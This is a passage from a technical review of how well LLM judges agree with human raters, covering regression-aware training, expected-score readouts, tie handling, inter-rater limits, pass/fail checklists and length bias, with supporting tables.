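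Most of the gains from regression-aware training therefore reflect closer agreement with models. On Mistral-7B, REAL's average Pearson correlation was 4.7 points higher than TRACT's. The difference was −0.7 points on Feedback Bench, 7.1 on Vicuna Bench, 7.2 on MT-Bench and 5.3 on FLASK. Only FLASK has human labels, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chiang and colleagues say whether they used those or the model labels. Even if they used the human labels, FLASK accounts for only 1.3 of the 4.7 points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that their results show "significantly higher alignment with human judgment".

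The pairwise test is better evidence of agreement with human raters, because people labelled all three of its benchmarks. REAL's lead over TRACT on these benchmarks was between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points. RAFT's lower errors on product reviews and sentence similarity were also measured against human labels, but the model doesn't grade another model's answer in either task.

### Whether gains against GPT-4 carry over

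FLASK allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of label. Kim and colleagues scored its answers with several judges and reported the Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and each set of labels.

| Judge | GPT-4's labels | Claude 3 Opus's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before training as a judge | 0.448 | 0.437 | 0.377 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.473 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.449 |
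| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.617 | 0.561 | 0.545 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.736 | – | 0.573 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.736 | 0.679 |

Training Prometheus 2 7B on GPT-4's labels raised its correlation with both GPT-4 and the human raters by 0.17 over Mistral-7B, the model it started from. The larger Prometheus 2 gained another 0.042 with GPT-4 but only 0.010 with the human raters. The choice of labels can also change which judge scores higher, as Prometheus 13B does better than Auto-J against GPT-4's labels but worse against human labels.

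An improvement in agreement with GPT-4's scores is some evidence of better agreement with human raters if it is large, but hardly any if it is small. REAL's improvements on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench are in between. Testing REAL on FLASK's human labels would show, with little extra work, whether it also agrees better with people.

In the original Prometheus study, the correlation with human scores on a sample covering 45 rubrics was 0.897 for Prometheus, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Prometheus's correlation on FLASK was half as high, at 0.449. Part of the difference may come from the answers, since some of the 45 rubrics came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4 wrote answers at five deliberately different levels of quality. The human scores came from nine crowdworkers, who also compared the judges' written feedback in the same task, and reading it could have influenced their scores.

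### Correlation with human ratings

Girrbach and colleagues tested the expected score against human ratings on FLASK and BiGGen Bench. The table compares the expected score with the rating the same judge writes on a ten-point scale. All figures are Pearson correlations.

| Judge | FLASK: written rating | FLASK: expected score | BiGGen: written rating | BiGGen: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
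| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | −0.11 |

The expected score agrees with human raters better than the written rating does in only two of the twelve comparisons. The Qwen results probably reflect the faulty readout discussed earlier, in which a score of 10 may count as a 1. But even for the other three judges, the expected score averages 0.50 on FLASK, against 0.52 for the written rating, and both average 0.45 on BiGGen Bench.

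Many of these differences are too small to interpret. With about 2,000 ratings, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.017, and the true standard error is larger because FLASK's answers come from only 200 prompts. As in the pairwise tests, the judge also writes feedback before the written rating but not before the expected score. The expected score seems to have neither helped nor clearly hurt agreement.

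The other continuous readouts were no more reliable. The yes-probability had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.38 with FLASK's human ratings for five of the six judges. A linear probe on Phi-4 reached 0.49 on BiGGen Bench, the best result for any readout of that judge, but only 0.33 on FLASK.

On BiGGen Bench, all the judges agreed much more with GPT-4 than with human raters. The expected scores of Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1 correlated at 0.69 to 0.73 with GPT-4's ratings and at 0.43 to 0.47 with human ratings. The two samples differ because GPT-4 rated many more answers than the people did, but the gap in correlation is far larger than any difference between readouts.

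### Two answers to the same prompt

The results differ when the task is to choose between two answers. The averages over ten benchmarks that Girrbach and colleagues report, given earlier, mix human and model labels. The next table shows accuracy on three sets that people labelled, for the judges whose expected scores worked. Ties are again broken at random.

| Judge | MT-Bench: written | MT-Bench: expected | HHH: written | HHH: expected | Auto-J: written | Auto-J: expected |
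|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 65% | 67% | 83% | 89% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 85% | 91% | 77% | 79% |
| Selene-1 70B | 65% | 68% | 87% | 92% | 77% | 79% |

Here the expected score wins all nine comparisons, by 2 to 6 percentage points. Wang, Zhang and Choi's results on MT-Bench comparisons with unanimous human raters also favor the expected score.

Why would a readout improve choices between answers without improving correlation? A correlation over a whole test set mostly depends on large differences, such as those between a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Suppose a judge's underlying scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and it rounds them to whole numbers. If the rounding errors are independent of everything else, they add about 1/12 to the variance, and the correlation with human ratings shrinks by a factor of

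1 / √(1 + 1/12) = 0.96

Rounding a judge's scores to whole points would lower a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings to 0.48, or only to 0.495 on a longer scale where the standard deviation might be 2 points. Rounding also turns many comparisons between answers to the same prompt into ties, because their scores are often less than a point apart. Using the expected score instead avoids these losses, which improves the comparisons considerably but barely changes the correlation.

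### The PandaLM test

Li and colleagues trained their probabilistic judges on Gemini's choices but also tested them on PandaLM, where three human experts compared each pair of answers. The reference label is the experts' majority choice. The figures for GPT-4 and JudgeLM come from the earlier JudgeLM study.

| Judge | Agreement with majority | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.47% | 0.6180 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 65.07% | 0.6192 |
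| Gemma-2-9B, supervised with reasoning | 72.47% | 0.6266 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | 73.17% | 0.6220 |
| Gemma-2-9B, logarithmic reward | 73.57% | 0.5176 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier reward | 72.97% | 0.5564 |

With about 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each agreement figure is about 1.4 points. The lead of nearly 7 points over GPT-4 is too large to attribute to chance, but the differences among the trained judges in the table could easily be due to chance. However, GPT-4 and the Brier-trained Gemma have almost equal F1 scores.

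The treatment of ties explains this. Li and colleagues treat the task as a choice among three classes: the first answer wins, the second wins, or they tie. For each class they calculate

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pairs the judge correctly puts in the class, FP the number it wrongly puts there and FN the number it misses. The reported F1 score is the plain average over the three classes. Ties count for a third of it, however rare they are.

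Ties seem to be rare. The logarithmic judge's recall, the share of a class that it finds, averages 0.5487 across the three classes. This is consistent with finding about 82% of the wins for each answer and none of the ties. If so, its 73.57% agreement with human raters implies that about one pair in ten is a tie. The same calculation for the supervised Qwen judge without reasoning gives the same estimate.

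We can use that share of ties to break down the other judges' published figures in the same way, if we assume that each judge identifies wins equally well for either answer.

| Judge | Human wins found | Human ties found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 66% | about 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Brier reward | about 79% | about 23% |

On this rough reconstruction, GPT-4 called far more ties than Gemma, many of them on pairs where the experts saw a winner. Gemma nearly always chose a winner, as one would expect, since every Gemini label it was trained on was either "A" or "B". Gemma is better at finding the preferred answer, and GPT-4 is better at finding pairs that people consider equal.

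A probability almost never equals exactly 0.5, so scoring ties requires a rule for which values count as one. Li and colleagues do not state their rule. A sensible rule would be to count probabilities within some distance of 0.5 as ties, and to choose that distance using a separate set of human labels. As with JudgeBench, there are no results for Gemma and Qwen before training, so the gain from training is unknown.

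Other human-labelled tests are just as sensitive to ties. Kim and colleagues measured judges' accuracy on MT-Bench's human comparisons twice, first leaving out the pairs that people had called ties, then including them and counting equal pointwise scores as a tie. Prometheus 2 7B was right 70.78% of the time without ties and 50.45% with them. The ranking of judges also changed. Mixtral was more accurate than Llama-2-Chat 70B without ties (71.42% to 60.88%) but less accurate with them (51.85% to 55.14%). A judge that reports unrounded expected scores would get nearly every human tie wrong under the second rule, because its scores for two responses are rarely exactly equal.

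### Limits set by human disagreement

Raters disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do. The usual benchmark for a judge is the agreement between two people, but this figure is not a true upper limit. Take the earlier example in which human ratings have a variance of 1, with 0.64 from differences between answers and 0.36 from disagreement about the same answer. Two individual raters then have a correlation of 0.64. A judge that always predicts the average rating does better:

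correlation with the average of m raters = √[0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/m)]

| Reference label | Another human rater | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| one rater | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| average of 3 raters | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| average of 10 raters | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The human rater's score includes that person's own deviations, and the perfect judge's score doesn't. A judge with a correlation of 0.75 would therefore agree better than a typical person with a single rater or the average of three, but still fall well short of what is possible. The table also shows that correlations from different studies are hard to compare, because the same judge has a much higher correlation when more people rate each answer.

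*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how disagreement among human raters affects their agreement with real language-model judges. Three experts had rated five models' answers to each of 50 instructions from the InfoBench dataset. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B rated the same answers, and the paper reports their expected scores. On overall ratings from 1 to 5, the judges agreed with people significantly more when all three experts had given the same rating. On student essays, the increase was significant for only one of the three topics. Labels that three people agree on are less noisy, which could raise agreement even if the judges did not distinguish clear-cut answers from ambiguous ones.

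Huynh and colleagues used expected scores throughout, so their results also show that a continuous readout does not remove this limit. A judge can't predict which rater happened to grade an answer, however fine its scores are.

According to Li and colleagues' summary, *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan et al., 2025) argues that standard correlation measures are not enough for testing judges, and proposes measures that group items by how uncertain the human labels are. A pooled agreement figure can hide how well a judge does on the clear items. Suppose people all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and a judge is right on 95% of the clear pairs. On the evenly split pairs, it matches a random rater only half the time, as any person would.

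| Share of clear pairs | Judge's agreement with a random rater | Another person's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 95.0% |

When people disagree on most pairs, the judge looks almost exactly as good as a human rater, but its error rate on the clear pairs is 5% in every row, while a person's is zero. These errors matter most because nobody would defend them, and they are visible only when the error rate on the clear pairs is reported separately.

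### The alternative annotator test

A developer usually wants to know whether the judge can take the place of a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a statistical procedure for this at the ACL conference in 2025, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same sample of items.
2. The researcher sets one person's labels aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the remaining raters. This is repeated for each person.
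3. A significance test determines whether the judge does well enough against each person, with an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.
4. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

The test compares the judge with the people it would replace, so it accounts for how much those people disagree with each other. The standard is lower on a subjective task, where people often differ, than on a task where they nearly always agree.

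Like any measure of distance from human ratings, the test favors scores near the middle of the range, because they are seldom far from any rating. Suppose three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 2, and the researcher sets aside the first rating. That 4 has a root mean squared distance of 1.41 from the remaining 4 and 2, and so does a judge's score of 4. A judge that reports an expected score of 3.6 has a distance of 1.17, so it beats the human rater on this answer, although it may only have been unsure. A developer who uses the test on continuous scores should therefore also check that the judge puts answers in the right order, which it cannot do by guessing near the middle.

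### Pass/fail verdicts on narrow criteria

Raters disagree less when the question is narrower. They may score the same answer anywhere from 2 to 5 for helpfulness, but they rarely differ on whether it states a dose in milligrams. Allowing the judge to give scores between "pass" and "fail" adds little on such narrow questions, because the ideal score is nearly always one or the other.

The MKA study (November 2026) found that judge and human verdicts agreed on 96.2% of pass/fail items, while human raters agreed with one another on 99.8%. The judge's agreement rate is far above any in the tests of overall quality, which supports using discrete verdicts on well-defined criteria. But the judge disagreed with humans on 3.8% of items, 19 times the 0.2% on which humans disagreed with one another. On items this clear, nearly all of that difference must be the judge's error.

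A September 2026 deployment study used panels of repeated pass/fail runs, which reduce random errors but not consistent ones. If an item deserves a pass and each run passes it with a probability of 0.9, the majority of five independent runs is right 99% of the time. If that probability is 0.3, the majority is right 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run. The share of runs that pass also estimates the yes-probability, so a result such as "four out of five" is a graded score.

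A list of pass/fail items can produce a graded score too. If v(i) is 1 when an answer passes item i and 0 when it fails, and w(i) is the weight of the item, the total is

score = Σ w(i) × v(i) / Σ w(i)

Ten equally weighted pass/fail items allow 11 different totals, as many as a 0–10 scale. Four items with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 allow 16 totals. Unlike a single rating of 7, the total comes with a record of which items the answer failed, so a person can check each one.

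Errors also tend to average out as the list grows. The next table gives the standard deviation of the resulting error, as a percentage of the full score, for a judge that is wrong on 3.8% of items, equally often in both directions. In the last column, errors on different items of the same list have a correlation of 0.2.

| Number of items | Chance that every verdict is right | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
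|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| 10 | 68% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 46% | 4.3% | 9.4% |

When errors are independent, more than half of the 20-item lists contain at least one mistake, but the total is usually close to correct. When errors are even mildly correlated, going from 10 to 20 items barely helps.

Huynh and colleagues found with InfoBench that correlated errors are a practical problem. Each InfoBench instruction comes with a list of yes/no questions, and the researchers compared an overall rating with two ways of asking these questions. The figures are Kendall correlations with the experts' judgments of the same kind.

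| Judge | Overall rating, 1–5 | Yes/no questions, asked separately | Yes/no questions, all in one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.470 | 0.445 | 0.166 |

When the judge answered all the questions in one request, its probabilities shifted heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute the weak results to confirmation bias, in which an early impression of the answer influences every later verdict. Asking each question separately avoided most of the problem, but it multiplies the number of requests by the number of questions.

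Even with separate requests, the answers to the yes/no questions matched human ratings less closely than the overall rating did. Huynh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the answers were added up with equal weights. If the instruction is to write a polite, 100-word letter in French, a polite 100-word letter in English meets two of the three requirements, but most readers would call it a failure. Part of the difference may also come from the measure of agreement, Kendall's tau-b. Yes/no labels often tie, and tau-b is lower when a continuous score separates tied items.

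The experts' own overall ratings and yes/no answers ranked the models' outputs differently, with a correlation of only 0.534, about the same as the 0.536 between GPT-4o's overall ratings and the experts'. A checklist and an overall rating evidently measure somewhat different things. Before replacing one with the other, a developer should have people use both on the same sample and fit the checklist's weights so that its total predicts the overall ratings.

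The results for essays were more favourable to narrow criteria, although these were graded on a scale instead of answered yes or no. On the essay topic with the most complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall rating correlated with the human rating at 0.437. When it scored each of the five criteria in a separate request, with added context and three example essays, the correlations were between 0.472 and 0.554. On the two topics with simpler rubrics, the overall ratings did about as well as the criteria or better.

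### Biases that remain

A continuous readout uses the same probabilities as the mode score, so it also reflects the judge's errors. Huynh and colleagues list a preference for longer text among the known weaknesses of judges. If a judge adds 0.1 points for every 100 words, a 500-word answer will have an expected score 0.3 points higher than an equally good 200-word answer.

If the judge rounds to whole numbers, a 0.3-point advantage for the longer answer leads to different scores in about 30% of pairs. The other 70% tie, and random tie-breaking gives the longer answer half of those, so it wins about 65% overall. With unrounded scores and no other source of variation, it wins every time. Rounding doesn't change the average advantage in points across many answers, but the longer answer is selected much more often when scores are continuous. This matters for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement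 learning, where a model can learn to write longer answers if doing so reliably raises its reward.

Training can reduce a bias or teach one, depending on the labels. Kim and colleagues kept the length of answers in Prometheus's training data similar at every score so that the judge could not learn to use length as a shortcut. Labels from real raters lack this safeguard. If people prefer longer answers, an accurate probabilistic judge will predict that preference, even though the longer answers may not be better.

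Judges may also favour answers from related models. For this reason, Li and colleagues used their Qwen judge, not their Gemma one, to estimate how often one Gemma model beats another. Neither the expected score nor regression-aware training corrects for this bias. Averaging over both answer orders deals with position bias, but length bias has no equally simple fix, because a longer answer may really be better.

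Human ratings can at least show whether a judge rewards length more than people do. For a sample of answers with both kinds of score on the same scale, a developer can fit the line

judge's score − human score = a + b × number of words

If b is clearly above zero, the judge gives longer answers more credit than the raters do. The constant a shows how generous the judge is overall. The same method works for other features, such as the number of bullet points or whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. Continuous scores make this check more precise because rounding adds noise to the left-hand side.
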